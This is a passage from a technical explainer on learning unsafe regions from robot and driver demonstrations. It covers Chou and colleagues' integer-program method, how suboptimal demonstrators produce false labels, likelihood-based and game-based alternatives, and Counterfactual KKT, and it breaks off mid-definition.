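| Final map | Exact | Similar to the U-shape | Nearly exact | Exact |

The final maps are much better than maps based on the guarantees alone. For the obstacle maps, the researchers also applied their preference for a short, smooth boundary. They describe the guaranteed-unsafe cells as a "significant underapproximation" of the true obstacles.

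#### The U and the two polygons

In the U-shape experiment, the guaranteed cells leave gaps near the long straight edges and deeper inside the obstacle, as the theory predicts. The smoothness preference fills these gaps.

The exact final map is impressive, but the preference for a short boundary suits this obstacle, a solid shape with straight sides and a short boundary for its size. The experiment doesn't show that the method would do as well with a ragged obstacle or a building with a courtyard. The method would probably mark the courtyard as unsafe, since filling it in would shorten the boundary and no demonstration could show that it was safe.

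In the second experiment, the vehicle's state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the demonstrator minimises the sum of squared changes in that state. The obstacle consists of two separate polygons, so the learner can't succeed by assuming a single connected shape. The researchers report results similar to those for the U, again with no false guarantees.

#### The Dubins' car

In the Dubins' car experiment, the learner falsely marks two cells to the upper left of the obstacle as unsafe. The 2018 paper describes them as a cluster.

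These cells come from alternatives that cut through the obstacle. The shortcut saves so much time that the car can pass through some extra cells and still finish sooner than the demonstration. If only one of an alternative's stored points lies in an unvisited cell, and that point is outside the obstacle, the learner wrongly infers that the cell is unsafe. The preference can't remove the error, because it only selects among maps that satisfy all the labels.

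The error also rises temporarily as the learner receives more demonstrations. Each one adds unsafe labels as well as safe cells, so it can narrow an existing list of suspect cells to one that is actually safe. A further demonstration through that cell would remove the mistake.

The two false cells have little effect on the reported error. The researchers call their measure the mean squared error, but they divide the square root of the total squared error by the number of cells. An 8-by-8 scene with cells 0.5 wide has 256 cells, so two wrong cells give an error of about 0.006. In an open area, those two cells would force a robot to take a small detour, but in a narrow gap they could make the goal unreachable.

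#### The steepness limit

In the terrain experiment, the learner recovers the steepness limit of 0.05 from a single demonstration from a standard motion planner. One drive can cover many of the safe steepness intervals, and each corresponds to a large area of ground.

The demonstration and the alternatives the demonstrator passed up can't by themselves prove that every slope in the unsafe range is unsafe. On smooth ground, a car can't reach a slope of 0.10 without first crossing slopes between 0.05 and 0.10. If the learner stores a point in every interval, the only interval it can prove unsafe is the first unsafe one, from 0.05 to 0.055. Any path that reaches a steeper interval also crosses that one, so at least two intervals could be what makes the path unsafe.

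The smoothness preference could explain the rest, because marking every steeper interval as unsafe leaves only one boundary between safe and unsafe, and stopping at 0.055 would create a second. The researchers don't say whether they used the preference in this experiment. A learner given the prior assumption that steeper ground is always more dangerous would reach the same answer with better justification.

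#### Constraints with a known shape

Two more experiments replace the grid with a box of unknown size. The box is the safe set, and everything outside it is unsafe.

The first uses a simulated seven-joint robot arm carrying something like a cup of water. The hand has to stay inside a region about 1 by 1.4 by 1 units and may tilt by no more than 3 degrees in two of its three angles. After seven demonstrations, the region the learner can guarantee is safe matches the true safe region exactly. The region it can guarantee is unsafe also matches the true one, except for a small gap in one of the tilt angles that the researchers expect more demonstrations to narrow.

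The second is the quadrotor experiment, in which two demonstrations are enough for the learner to recover both regions exactly.

In both cases the learner can guarantee that states outside the box are unsafe, even well beyond the Δx shell. It needs to know that the safe set is a box, but it doesn't need a smoothness preference. The simulated constraints were boxes, so these experiments can't show how well the method works when the safe set has another shape.

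## What goes wrong when the demonstrator is not optimal

Suppose that every cell in the five-by-two grid is safe and a driver takes demonstration A out of habit, perhaps because a fallen branch used to block (3,1). The drive has a cost of 4.83 and the straight path has a cost of 4, so the learner infers that (3,1) is guaranteed unsafe, just as it would if there were a wreck there. The true unsafe set is empty, but all 16 sets that the learner has not ruled out contain (3,1).

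This driver spent 21% more than necessary. When a vehicle can move continuously, much smaller errors have the same effect. For example, the two-step vehicle travels from (0,0) to (4,0) and minimises the sum of its squared step lengths. With no obstacle, the best waypoint is (2,0), which gives a sum of 8. If a demonstrator stops at (2, 0.1) instead, the sum is 8.02, only 0.25% higher, but the learner labels every waypoint within 0.1 of (2,0) unsafe.

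If the demonstrator misses the best waypoint by a distance r, the cost exceeds the minimum by a fraction r²/4. The cost changes little near its minimum, so even a slightly suboptimal demonstrator can miss the waypoint by a large distance. On a trip 4 units long, an excess of 1% produces a false disc of radius 0.2, and an excess of 10% produces one of radius 0.63.

### The longer way round

A demonstrator can also be far from the best trajectory without making a visible mistake. Suppose a driver has to get from (1,2) to (5,2) on a grid with five columns and four rows, where (3,2) and (3,3) are unsafe. Passing below the obstacle, through (3,1), costs 4.83. Passing above it, through (3,4), costs 5.66. A driver who takes the cheapest route above is at a *local optimum*, because no small change would make the route cheaper, but the *global optimum* is the route below.

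The learner labels the routes below the obstacle unsafe because they cost less. At first this does little harm, since each of these routes has several unvisited cells. But suppose two other drivers make short trips, one from (2,2) to (2,3) and one from (4,2) to (4,3). Now (3,1) is the only unvisited cell on one of the routes below the obstacle, so the learner marks that cell as guaranteed unsafe, and a robot using this map will always take the longer route.

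In their 2020 paper on the KKT conditions, Chou and colleagues criticise their own earlier work for requiring nearly globally optimal demonstrations, which they say "can be unreasonable" because people are not always experts at a task. In their example, a learner that assumes global optimality marks safe space as unsafe, although a thin horizontal obstacle would be enough to explain why the demonstration is locally optimal.

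The KKT method avoids this error because it only uses the fact that small changes would not have helped, but it can learn less as a result. Chou and colleagues prove that, given enough demonstrations and samples, any state a learner could prove unsafe from locally optimal demonstrations could also be proved unsafe from globally optimal ones, but the reverse is false. In one of their examples, the global assumption lets the learner guarantee that a region of a box-shaped obstacle is unsafe. Under the local assumption, an obstacle with no thickness explains the same demonstrations, so the learner can't guarantee that any area is unsafe.

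Local optimality is still a strict requirement for a person. The driver who stops at (2, 0.1) on an empty plane isn't at a local optimum either, and a learner that required the KKT conditions to hold exactly would infer an obstacle edge there. For human demonstrations, Chou and colleagues instead look for the constraint that minimises the total violation of the conditions. They point out that this version has no guarantee, because nobody generally knows how much a given excess in cost violates the KKT conditions.

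The researchers compared the two approaches on a simulated robot bartender. The arm has to deliver a drink without spilling it, hitting the furniture or coming too close to the customer, and the learner has to find 15 unknown numbers that describe these limits. The KKT method recovered all the safe and unsafe regions exactly from five human demonstrations in virtual reality. The sampling method sometimes became less accurate because some of the trajectories it had labelled unsafe were safe. It also failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe, but they attribute that to a shortage of samples.

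#### Drivers who can't see the whole scene

Some demonstrators are neither globally nor locally optimal, even though they plan perfectly with the information they have. A driver who can't see the far end of an obstacle may start round the wrong side, reach a dead end and turn back. Knuth, Chou and colleagues say in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations* (2020) that neither the sampling method nor the KKT method applies to such a driver.

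One approach replaces the assumption of optimality with a model of what the demonstrator could see. The demonstrator is a point that sees in every direction but not through obstacles. It follows the shortest path to the goal around the obstacles it has seen so far, and replans as it sees more of the scene. The learner looks for arrangements of obstacles in which each stage of the journey followed the path that looked shortest at the time. A proposed new path is certainly unsafe if every arrangement that fits the demonstration blocks it. Otherwise it is possibly safe.

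If the demonstrator couldn't have known about a shorter route, not taking it is therefore no evidence that the route is unsafe. But Knuth and colleagues' model assumes two dimensions, path length as the cost, and obstacles made of straight line segments. For their search to be complete, each obstacle must also have an end at one of the demonstrator's turning points, which rules out obstacles that the demonstrator saw but never touched. The complete search is not entirely tractable, so their experiments use a heuristic version that may miss valid obstacle arrangements.

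### A margin for error

The simplest fix is the margin from the earlier proof. If the demonstrator's cost is at most (1 + δ) times the optimum, the learner labels an alternative unsafe only when it costs less than c(ξ) / (1 + δ), because no safe trajectory can cost that little. The learner needs a value for δ but not the optimal cost. A smaller margin could mislabel a safe trajectory as unsafe, because when the demonstrator is exactly at the limit, the lowest-cost safe trajectory costs exactly c(ξ) / (1 + δ).

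Chou and colleagues warn that the learner may learn little this way if δ is large. On the five-by-two grid, the learner stops labeling the straight path unsafe once δ reaches 0.207, because 4.83 divided by 1.207 is about 4, the length of that path. This prevents a false label when the driver detours out of habit. But it also stops the learner from finding a real wreck at (3,1), because a driver avoiding a wreck would produce the same recording.

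The same wreck is harder to detect on a longer road, because the detour makes up a smaller share of the trip:

| Columns in the grid | Straight path | Detour round one cell | δ at which the label disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.83 | 0.207 |
| 7 | 6 | 6.83 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.83 | 0.092 |
| 20 | 19 | 19.83 | 0.044 |

With δ = 0.1, the learner can find the wreck on the seven-column road but not on the ten-column one. Short tasks that lead straight past a hazard are therefore much more useful than long ones that happen to pass it.

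#### The margin and short stretches

The margin can also rule out the most informative alternatives. These move one waypoint and keep the rest of the demonstration, so they can prove a particular cell unsafe. Suppose a demonstration has 100 steps, each with cost 1. Moving one waypoint changes two steps, so it can save at most 2% of the total cost. If δ is greater than about 0.02, no such alternative can pass the threshold, even if the cell it enters is unsafe.

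The learner can't avoid this problem by applying δ to the two steps alone, because a driver who is within 10% of the optimum over a whole trip may have incurred all of the excess cost in one wobble. If costs add up from step to step and are never negative, a stretch can produce a label only if it accounts for more than δ/(1 + δ) of the total cost. With δ = 0.1, that is one eleventh of the total. Alternatives to longer stretches change more waypoints, so there are more waypoints that could have made the alternative unsafe.

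#### The margin and sampling

Many of the samples also become useless. Chou and colleagues say that the learner can sample as before and keep only the trajectories whose cost is below the threshold. In the two-step example with a real obstacle, the demonstration has a cost of 10 and the straight path has a cost of 8. With δ = 0.1 the threshold is 9.09, and about 55% of the disc of lower-cost waypoints gives trajectories below it (ignoring the limit on step length).

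That share falls quickly with more waypoints. If the same kind of trip has eight free waypoints instead of one, and the demonstration's cost is again 25% higher than the straight path's, only about 0.8% of uniform samples fall below the threshold. Almost all the volume of a 16-dimensional ellipsoid is close to its surface, where alternatives have nearly the same cost as the demonstration. The learner could lower the cost limit before sampling, but it would then need to find a starting trajectory inside the smaller set, because the demonstration would be outside it.

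### Labels with a probability

The learner can give each alternative a probability of being unsafe instead of discarding every alternative above the threshold. An alternative that costs half as much as the demonstration is more suspicious than one that costs 1% less, so it can get a higher probability.

Chou and colleagues change the integer program to accommodate this. Each cell now has a number Õ(z) between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the cell is unsafe. The conditions become:

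- For every demonstration, the sum of Õ(z) over the cells it visits is 0.
- For every alternative that is unsafe with probability p, the sum of Õ(z) over the cells it visits is at least p.

The second condition is that the probabilities of the cells on the alternative sum to at least p. This sum is the expected number of unsafe cells on the alternative, which is at least p because an unsafe alternative visits at least one unsafe cell. The solver then finds the lowest-energy probabilities that meet these conditions, as in the earlier version that prefers smooth maps.

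The program is a *relaxation* of the integer program because its variables can be fractions, not only 0 or 1. When every p is 1, its other conditions are the same as before.

#### What the fractions can hide

Fractional probabilities can cause a crash even when the labels are certain. In demonstration B with a wreck at (3,1), the straight path is certain to be unsafe and any of three cells could be the cause, so their probabilities must add up to at least 1. Minimising the smoothness energy gives 0.38 for (3,1) and 0.31 for each of its neighbours. A robot that avoids only cells with a probability above a half will therefore drive down the straight path and hit the wreck. The integer program would have required at least one of the three cells to be 1.

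Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed program does not guarantee that the marked cells are unsafe. In their experiments, using prior assumptions in this way improved the recovered maps.

The program also combines evidence rather crudely. Suppose two drivers whose mistakes are independent each provide an alternative on which cell z is the only suspect, and each alternative is unsafe with probability 0.5. Together they should make the learner more confident that z is unsafe than either does alone. But both conditions require only that Õ(z) be at least 0.5, so the solver can leave it at 0.5. A single overconfident label with p = 1 forces Õ(z) to 1, regardless of how many doubtful labels there are.

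### The driving-simulator study

Chou and colleagues tested the second repair on people. They recorded human steering commands in a driving simulator, using the Dubins' car model. The drivers had to get round an orange box and pass between some trees, and the cost was the time the drive took. For a demonstration of cost c, the researchers chose these probabilities for an alternative of cost c′:

| Cost of the alternative | Probability that it is unsafe |
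|---|---|
| Less than 0.9c | 1 |
| 0.9c to c | 1 − (c′ − 0.9c) / 0.1c |

The probability is 1 at 0.9c, 0.5 at 0.95c and 0 at c. One way to derive this rule is to assume that the best safe drive is equally likely to cost anything between 0.9c and c, and that an alternative counts as unsafe only if it costs less than the best safe drive. On this reading, the researchers assumed that drivers waste 5% of their time on average and never more than 10%.

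This experiment had the highest error of the grid experiments. Chou and colleagues say they expected this, because the learner may mislabel some trajectories.

The driving study's error is not quite comparable with the errors in the other experiments. The error measure divides by the number of cells, so each mistake counts for more on a small grid. Judging by the plots, the driving scene has about 80 cells, so one wrong cell adds about 0.0125 to the error of an otherwise perfect map. In the main Dubins' car experiment, which has 256 cells, it adds about 0.004. The driving study also relied entirely on the relaxed program, whose fractional values count as errors even when they point to the right cells. So its higher error doesn't measure how much the drivers' mistakes hurt the inference.

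The researchers also state that, despite the imperfect driving, every guaranteed-unsafe cell lies within a padded version of the true unsafe set. The proof assumes that every labelled trajectory enters the unsafe set, which may not hold here. Even if it did, the padding is about 10 units in a scene about 10 units wide, so the result would barely limit where those cells could be.

#### Where 0.9 comes from

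Treating everything below 0.9c as certainly unsafe amounts to assuming that δ is at most 0.111. Chou and colleagues give no reason for choosing this figure.

A 10% margin may not be cautious. On the five-by-two grid, 90% of the habitual detour's cost of 4.83 is 4.35, so the learner would still label the straight path certainly unsafe. On the four-row grid, 90% of 5.66 is 5.09 and the safe lower route costs 4.83, so the learner would still label the lower side unsafe. The margin may cover unsteady steering, but a driver who chooses the wrong side of an obstacle can easily exceed it.

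In a simulator, researchers know where the obstacles are, so they can check the figure by computing the time of the fastest safe drive and dividing each person's time by it. On a real road the fastest safe drive is unknown, but the same drivers could first complete a few trips on a course with known obstacles. Their results would give a distribution of δ for that group and that kind of task, and the probabilities could follow that distribution instead of a straight line. The measurements would need to include some tasks with two ways round an obstacle, or they would miss the largest errors.

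#### The same figure for a robot arm

In the virtual-reality experiment with the seven-joint arm, Chou and colleagues used 0.9 as a strict threshold. The safe range for one of the hand's three angles covered the full circle, but after the first few demonstrations the learner had marked some of that range unsafe. The researchers attribute this to not knowing exactly how far the demonstrator was from the optimum. In the fifth and last demonstration, the angle came close to both ends of its range, which greatly reduced the error.

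The learner recovered because somebody happened to demonstrate the angles it had wrongly ruled out. With four demonstrations, it would have kept most of the false limit, and no one could have detected the error from those four recordings.

### How a false label spreads

On a plain grid, a false label can only add to the guaranteed-unsafe cells. It can't make an unvisited cell guaranteed safe, so at worst the robot takes unnecessary detours or can't find a route.

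This protection doesn't extend to the single map the solver picks by smoothness. Suppose a true label leaves two candidates for the unsafe cell, a and b, which aren't neighbours. The unsafe cell is a, which lies next to a guaranteed-unsafe cell, so marking it lengthens the boundary by two edges. Marking b would add four, because none of its neighbours are marked unsafe. The solver correctly marks a.

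Suppose we add a false label with suspects b and c, where c also stands alone. Marking b satisfies both labels and adds four edges. Marking a would require marking b or c as well, which adds six in total. The solver therefore switches to b, and the map shows a as safe, although a is a real hazard and the false label was about another part of the grid.

#### A trench of known length

If the learner knows the shape of the unsafe set, a false label can lead it to *guarantee* that a dangerous place is safe. Suppose a trench blocks part of a road, and vehicles can cross everywhere else. The trench runs from position 6 to position 8, but the learner knows only that it is 2 units long.

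A driver starts 4 units south of the road at position 3 and has to reach a point 4 units north of it, also at position 3. The shortest trip crosses the road at position 3 and is 8 units long. Out of habit, the driver crosses at position 2 instead, which makes the trip 8.25 units long, only 3% longer than the shortest one.

Crossing anywhere between 2 and 4 would have been shorter, so the learner labels all those crossings unsafe. The stretch from 2 to 4 is the only one of length 2 that contains them all. The learner therefore infers that the trench is there and every other position is safe, and it guarantees that a robot can cross at 7.

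The learner doesn't need to know the exact length to make this mistake. If it knows only that there is a single trench, it will be unsure about position 7 until another driver safely crosses at 5. The trench can't extend past 5 without including that crossing, so the learner rules out every position beyond 5. Knowing the shape allows inferences like this one about places that nobody has visited, but those inferences are only as reliable as the labels.

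A margin helps here only up to a point. Under the 0.9 rule, the driver who crosses at 2 produces no labels, because 90% of 8.25 is less than 8. A driver who crosses at 1 travels 8.94 and produces labels for crossings between about 2.55 and 3.45. Any trench of length 2 that contains these crossings ends before 4.6, so the learner again guarantees that position 7 is safe. Without the margin, this driver's labels would have covered everything from 1 to 5. No trench of length 2 could contain that whole range, so the learner would at least have detected a problem.

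#### When the safe set is the box

The robot arm was less exposed to this danger because its *safe* set was a box. The smallest box containing all the demonstrated points satisfies every label that any larger box does, because a smaller safe box leaves more points outside. So if some box fits the data, the learner can guarantee safety only inside that smallest box, however many labels are false. If the demonstrations are safe and the true safe set is a box, everything inside the smallest box is safe.

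Chou and colleagues say that for box-shaped constraints, the learned safe set is always an inner approximation. If some labels are false, this can hold only when the box describes the safe set. The guarantee fails for the trench, because the trench is a one-dimensional box that describes the unsafe set.

### One bad demonstration is enough

In the basic program, each label is a condition that every possible unsafe set has to meet, so adding correct labels doesn't offset a false one. Many statistical methods instead average over their data, so a few bad examples have a small effect.

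Suppose that 5% of demonstrations cost more than (1 + δ) times the optimum, independently of each other. The probability that a set of 50 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

With fourteen demonstrations, it is more likely than not that at least one breaks the bound. To keep that probability below 5% with 50 demonstrations, each could have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it.

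When a demonstration breaks the bound, at least the lowest-cost safe trajectory for that task falls below the threshold. The sampler may not find it or a similar one. If it does, the trajectory is falsely labeled unsafe, but so many of its states could explain the label that the learner may not conclude that any particular state is unsafe. Even so, the learner's guarantee no longer holds, and it has no way to check whether it has made an error.

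A larger δ makes violations rarer but leaves fewer useful labels. Collecting more demonstrations also makes it harder to choose δ, because the bound has to cover the worst demonstration in the set, and the worst of 500 will usually be worse than the worst of 50. The designer then has to accept a larger margin, filter out poor demonstrations, or give up the guarantee.

Real mistakes may not be independent. If all the drivers are used to the same detour, a set of 50 recordings could contain either no bad demonstrations or 50. A set with 50 bad demonstrations is especially difficult because the recordings are consistent with each other.

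### When the data contradict each other

As in the Dubins' car experiment, good demonstrations can make a false label worse before they show that it is false. Suppose the five-by-two grid is empty, the first driver follows the path in demonstration B out of habit, and two later drivers pass through (2,1) and (4,1). The learner now labels (3,1) guaranteed unsafe, although neither later driver made a mistake.

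If a fourth driver goes through (3,1), the program has no solution. The relaxed program has no solution either, even when the label is doubtful. For example, if the straight path is unsafe with probability 0.3, the sum must be at least 0.3, but it is 0.

Chou and colleagues resolve such conflicts by discarding the labelled trajectory and keeping the demonstration. This is sensible, because the learner has seen somebody complete the demonstration and has only inferred the label. But they introduced the rule for cases where the labelled path did enter the unsafe set and none of the stored points fell inside it, whereas the label itself is false when the demonstrator is suboptimal.

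In that case, the rule throws away useful information. If the straight path turns out to be safe, the first driver's cost was at least 20.7% above the optimum (4.83/4 ≈ 1.207). Every label based on an alternative that cost 4 or more for this task is then unsupported, because the demonstrator passed up a safe trajectory at that cost. The same driver's other recordings also deserve less trust, but removing only the trajectory that caused the conflict leaves all the labels from those recordings in place.

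#### Choosing which labels to drop

For constraints of known shape, Chou and colleagues use *slack variables*, which let the solver switch off individual labels. The solver looks for a constraint that satisfies all the demonstrations while switching off as few labels as possible. Chou and colleagues used this method in the experiment with the human-controlled arm to ensure that the program had a solution.

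The solver now settles conflicts between labels by majority, but it counts each sampled trajectory separately, even when many come from the same demonstration. In the trench example, suppose a careful driver has to cross from position 7 to the opposite side and takes the shortest way round, crossing at 8. This produces true labels between 6 and 8, while the habitual driver's false labels are between 2 and 4. No trench of length 2 can satisfy labels from both groups, so the solver keeps the larger group. If the learner has sampled 5,000 alternatives from the careful driver and 6,000 from the habitual driver, it drops all the true labels and wrongly guarantees that the real trench is safe.

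Giving each demonstration the same total weight would produce a tie in this case, which would at least reflect the evidence more accurately. The outcome would also no longer depend on how long the sampler ran for each driver.

#### Errors that nothing contradicts

The learner can correct a false label only if the data conflict with it. After the habitual demonstration A on the empty grid, the program has 16 solutions, all of them wrong. A solution can exist even when labels are false, because the labels only have to be compatible with each other and with the demonstrations.

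Like the couriers on the same round, drivers with the same habit may never visit (3,1), so the error can last indefinitely. A robot that plans with the learned map also avoids the cell, so recording its own journeys adds no evidence about it. The map may even look more reliable over time, as more trips avoid the cell.

Someone could test the cell by asking an expert to drive from (2,1) to (4,1), where the direct route takes two steps through (3,1). If the expert drives straight across, the conflict shows that the label is false. But if the expert goes round by (3,2) out of habit, a route 41% longer, the learner will add a second false label and treat it as confirmation of the first.

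## Methods that treat cheaper alternatives as uncertain evidence

The integer program treats a habitual detour as proof that the alternative was unsafe the first time it happens. The relaxed program with probabilistic labels is more cautious, but it can't combine two doubtful labels into a stronger one. Later methods still treat a passed-up alternative as possibly unsafe, but they accumulate the evidence gradually or spread it over many states.

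### Expecting some inefficiency

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a demonstrator who usually chooses cheap trajectories but not always the cheapest. The probability of taking trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = e^(−βc(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−βc) over every trajectory that the constraints allow. The number β describes how reliably the demonstrator keeps the cost down. At zero, all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser.

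Forbidding a cell removes every trajectory through it, which makes Z smaller and the remaining trajectories more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing a demonstration. Among the cells that no demonstration enters, the learner forbids the one that a noisy demonstrator would be most likely to enter.

On the five-by-two grid, with β = 1 and trips limited to four moves, the straight path has a probability of 26% if every cell is safe, and each of the six paths of length 4.83 has 11%. If (3,1) is unsafe, only four paths remain, each with a probability of 25%. Demonstration A is therefore only 2.2 times as likely with a wreck at (3,1) as without one.

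If ten drivers independently choose among those four paths, the ratio rises to about 2,400. Raising β to 5 gives a ratio of 17 for a single detour, because a more reliable driver is less likely to waste distance. But the ten-driver calculation assumes independence, and ten drivers with the same habit would produce the same ratio on an empty grid.

The model allows for inefficient driving but assumes that no driver violates a constraint. If a single recording passes through (3,1), the learner cannot infer that the cell is forbidden, even if a hundred other drivers avoided it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the learner can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

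#### Knowing when to stop

Forbidding one more unvisited cell never makes the demonstrations less likely, so an unrestricted learner would forbid everything that nobody visited. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, choosing whichever removes the most probability from the trajectories still allowed. They stop when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a threshold, measuring fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted and recorded distributions of trajectories match.

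After i steps, this procedure has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and never falls below 63%. The bound does not show whether the chosen constraints are real.

With few demonstrations, the learner can easily forbid too much. After demonstration A alone, forbidding (3,1) lowers the divergence from 2.17 to 1.39. Forbidding (2,2) and (4,2) then lowers it by 0.69 each, well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their main experiments, so the learner forbids these two safe cells as well. It does so because the likelihood counts every path not taken as evidence, including paths with the same cost as the demonstration. If four drivers between them take all four detours, (3,1) is the only cell left to forbid. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the number of false constraints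 also falls as the number of demonstrations grows.

They say the likelihood provides a principled way to rank possible constraints, which they say Chou and colleagues lacked. The ranking can still be wrong. After demonstration B, the learner's first choice is (2,1) or (4,1), because paths through each make up 61% of the probability on an empty grid, compared with 54% for paths through (3,1), where the wreck is.

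The learner also misses constraints that rarely affect the agents' behavior. In one simulation, agents travelled from the bottom left corner of a grid to the bottom right corner, and one of the true constraints banned diagonal moves up and to the left. The learner didn't find this constraint because hardly any agent would have made that move without it.

#### People walking round an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first recorded people crossing the empty floor and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a distance-based reward to these walks, rather than assuming a cost function. This handles habits well, because some of what people do without an obstacle goes into the reward instead of the constraint.

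The learner found an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but these made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. With a lower threshold, it might have marked the whole obstacle, but also more cells outside it.

The formula for P(ξ) is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the approach to systems with random outcomes. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood and represents the constraint as a neural network. Later work uses its method as a standard baseline.

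### Forbidding whatever earns more than the expert

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* describes constraint learning as a two-player game. The policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward without violating the current constraint more than the expert does. The constraint player picks the constraint that most penalises the policies found so far relative to the expert. Over many rounds, the constraint comes to forbid high-reward behaviour that the expert passed up.

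Write J(π, r) for the expected reward of a policy π and J(π, c) for its expected total violation of a constraint c. If the true constraint c* is among the constraints that the second player may choose, at least one round produces a policy for which

J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c*) ≤ J(π_E, c*) + ε̄T,

where π_E is the expert's policy, T is the length of the task and ε̄ is an error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

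The first inequality holds because the expert's own policy is always one of the policy player's options. For the second, the constraint player uses an algorithm that does almost as well over many rounds as any single fixed constraint would have, including c*. The policy in each round is no worse than the expert under the chosen constraint, so averaged over the rounds it can't be much worse than the expert under c* either.

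Neither step assumes that the expert earns as much reward as possible, so the result also covers inefficient experts. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the actions of a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant. The learner didn't recover the constraint exactly, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

The theorem guarantees how the learner behaves, but not that it locates the unsafe set. On the empty five-by-two grid, a learner could satisfy both inequalities while copying the habitual detour and forbidding (3,1) forever. If the expert sometimes drives through a wreck, the theorem allows the learner to do so as often. The researchers argue that recovering the constraint itself requires such strong assumptions that it is the wrong goal for realistic problems. Their condition for exact recovery requires a distinct optimal expert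 for every combination of state and action, which means 80 experts for a grid with ten cells and eight directions of travel.

They also criticise Chou and colleagues' theory for not handling suboptimal experts. This is somewhat unfair, since the margin δ covers experts whose inefficiency has a known limit, though the new theorem doesn't need such a limit.

#### Why one task is not enough

The constraint player has an incentive to forbid too much. If the policy player's behaviour is partly random, it eventually visits every reachable state, so the constraint player can gain by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit.

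One way to handle this problem is to use several tasks that share one constraint. In a test of this method, a simulated ant could pass through the walls of a maze but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner received expert data for ten routes. A network trained on one route predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten routes recovered most of the maze.

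The researchers prove that a constraint learned from enough tasks, drawn at random from some distribution, also works for new tasks from that distribution. This guarantee holds only on average over tasks, so a robot could still behave unsafely on a rare one.

### Unsafe trips made of mostly unlabelled states

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) addresses the question of which part of an alternative is unsafe. It borrows a technique for learning from data in which only some of the positive examples have labels. The demonstrated states are known to be safe, while the states on a higher-reward trajectory have no labels because some are safe and some are not.

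A trained policy proposes alternative trajectories, and the learner keeps those whose reward exceeds the demonstration's by a margin based on δ. Peng and Billard believe that every trajectory the learner keeps breaks the constraint. They treat the states in these trajectories as a mixture of safe and unsafe, but the inference about each whole trajectory is the same as before.

This margin has a problem when rewards are negative. The rule keeps an alternative if (1 − δ) times its reward is at least the demonstration's reward. In two of the experiments, the reward is minus the path length, and multiplying a negative number by 1 − δ makes it larger, so the rule with δ = 0.03, read literally, keeps paths up to about 3% *longer* than the demonstration.

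The learner treats an unlabelled state as reliably unsafe if its average distance to the k nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. A neural network then learns to separate these states from the demonstrated ones, and the policy uses the updated constraint to propose new alternatives.

After demonstration B, the suspect cells are (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1). With k = 3, their average distances from the demonstrated cells are 1.14, 1.28 and 1.14. A threshold of 1.2 would correctly mark only (3,1), which the integer program can't do. But a threshold of 1.1 would mark all three cells, and a threshold of 1.3 would mark none. The rule also works best when unsafe states are far from the demonstrations, but an efficient driver passes right next to an obstacle. Peng and Billard partly correct for this by adding the state from each alternative that is closest to those already marked.

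In a task where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the learned policy spent less than 1% of its steps in the unsafe region. The learner found 94% of that region, but only 48% of what it marked as unsafe really was. This much caution may be acceptable in open space but a serious nuisance in a crowded kitchen. Peng and Billard say that the results depend quite strongly on the threshold, and that some choice of this kind is hard to avoid because infinitely many constraints fit the data.

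*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) instead trains a classifier to tell demonstrated states from unlabelled ones, then corrects for the safe states in the unlabelled group by shifting the classifier's threshold.

Peng and Billard also say they avoid the network-based likelihood method because it can mark demonstrated states as unsafe, which can't happen in the integer program. Training the network pushes every state that the current policy visits towards "unsafe" and every demonstrated state towards "safe". These two goals conflict because the policy and the expert often visit the same states.

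### Alternatives from recorded data

ICSDICE, a 2024 method by Quan and colleagues, learns from recordings of a safe expert and of policies that may have broken the constraint, instead of by trial and error. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses these recordings to construct a distribution of behaviour that earns more reward than the expert and violates the constraint. The regions this behaviour visits are likely unsafe. This applies the inference by Chou and colleagues to a distribution instead of a single trajectory. The method doesn't have to search for new trajectories, but whether places that appear in neither set of recordings are safe remains unknown.

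### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual KKT, replaces the risky recordings with predictions. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and control.
2. Pick a short window of a demonstration, 24 steps long in the main experiments.
3. Add random noise to the expert's controls and use the network to predict where each altered sequence would lead. A predicted sequence of this kind is called a *rollout*. The learner makes 64 per window.
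4. Predict the result of the expert's original controls with the same network, so that both sides of the comparison contain similar prediction errors.
5. Keep a rollout if its reward, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after the window, is higher than the expert's.
6. Train a second network, ĉ, to be positive on the rollouts it kept and zero or negative on the demonstrations.

The rollouts start from demonstrated states, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as close to the demonstrations. But in the locomotion experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, while the controls can only range from −1 to 1, so at least 61% of the altered control values end up at a limit. The network has to predict the effects of fairly violent movements from examples of an expert moving well.

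#### The lemma

Suppose the expert is in state x_i at time i. For any sequence of H controls from that state, define

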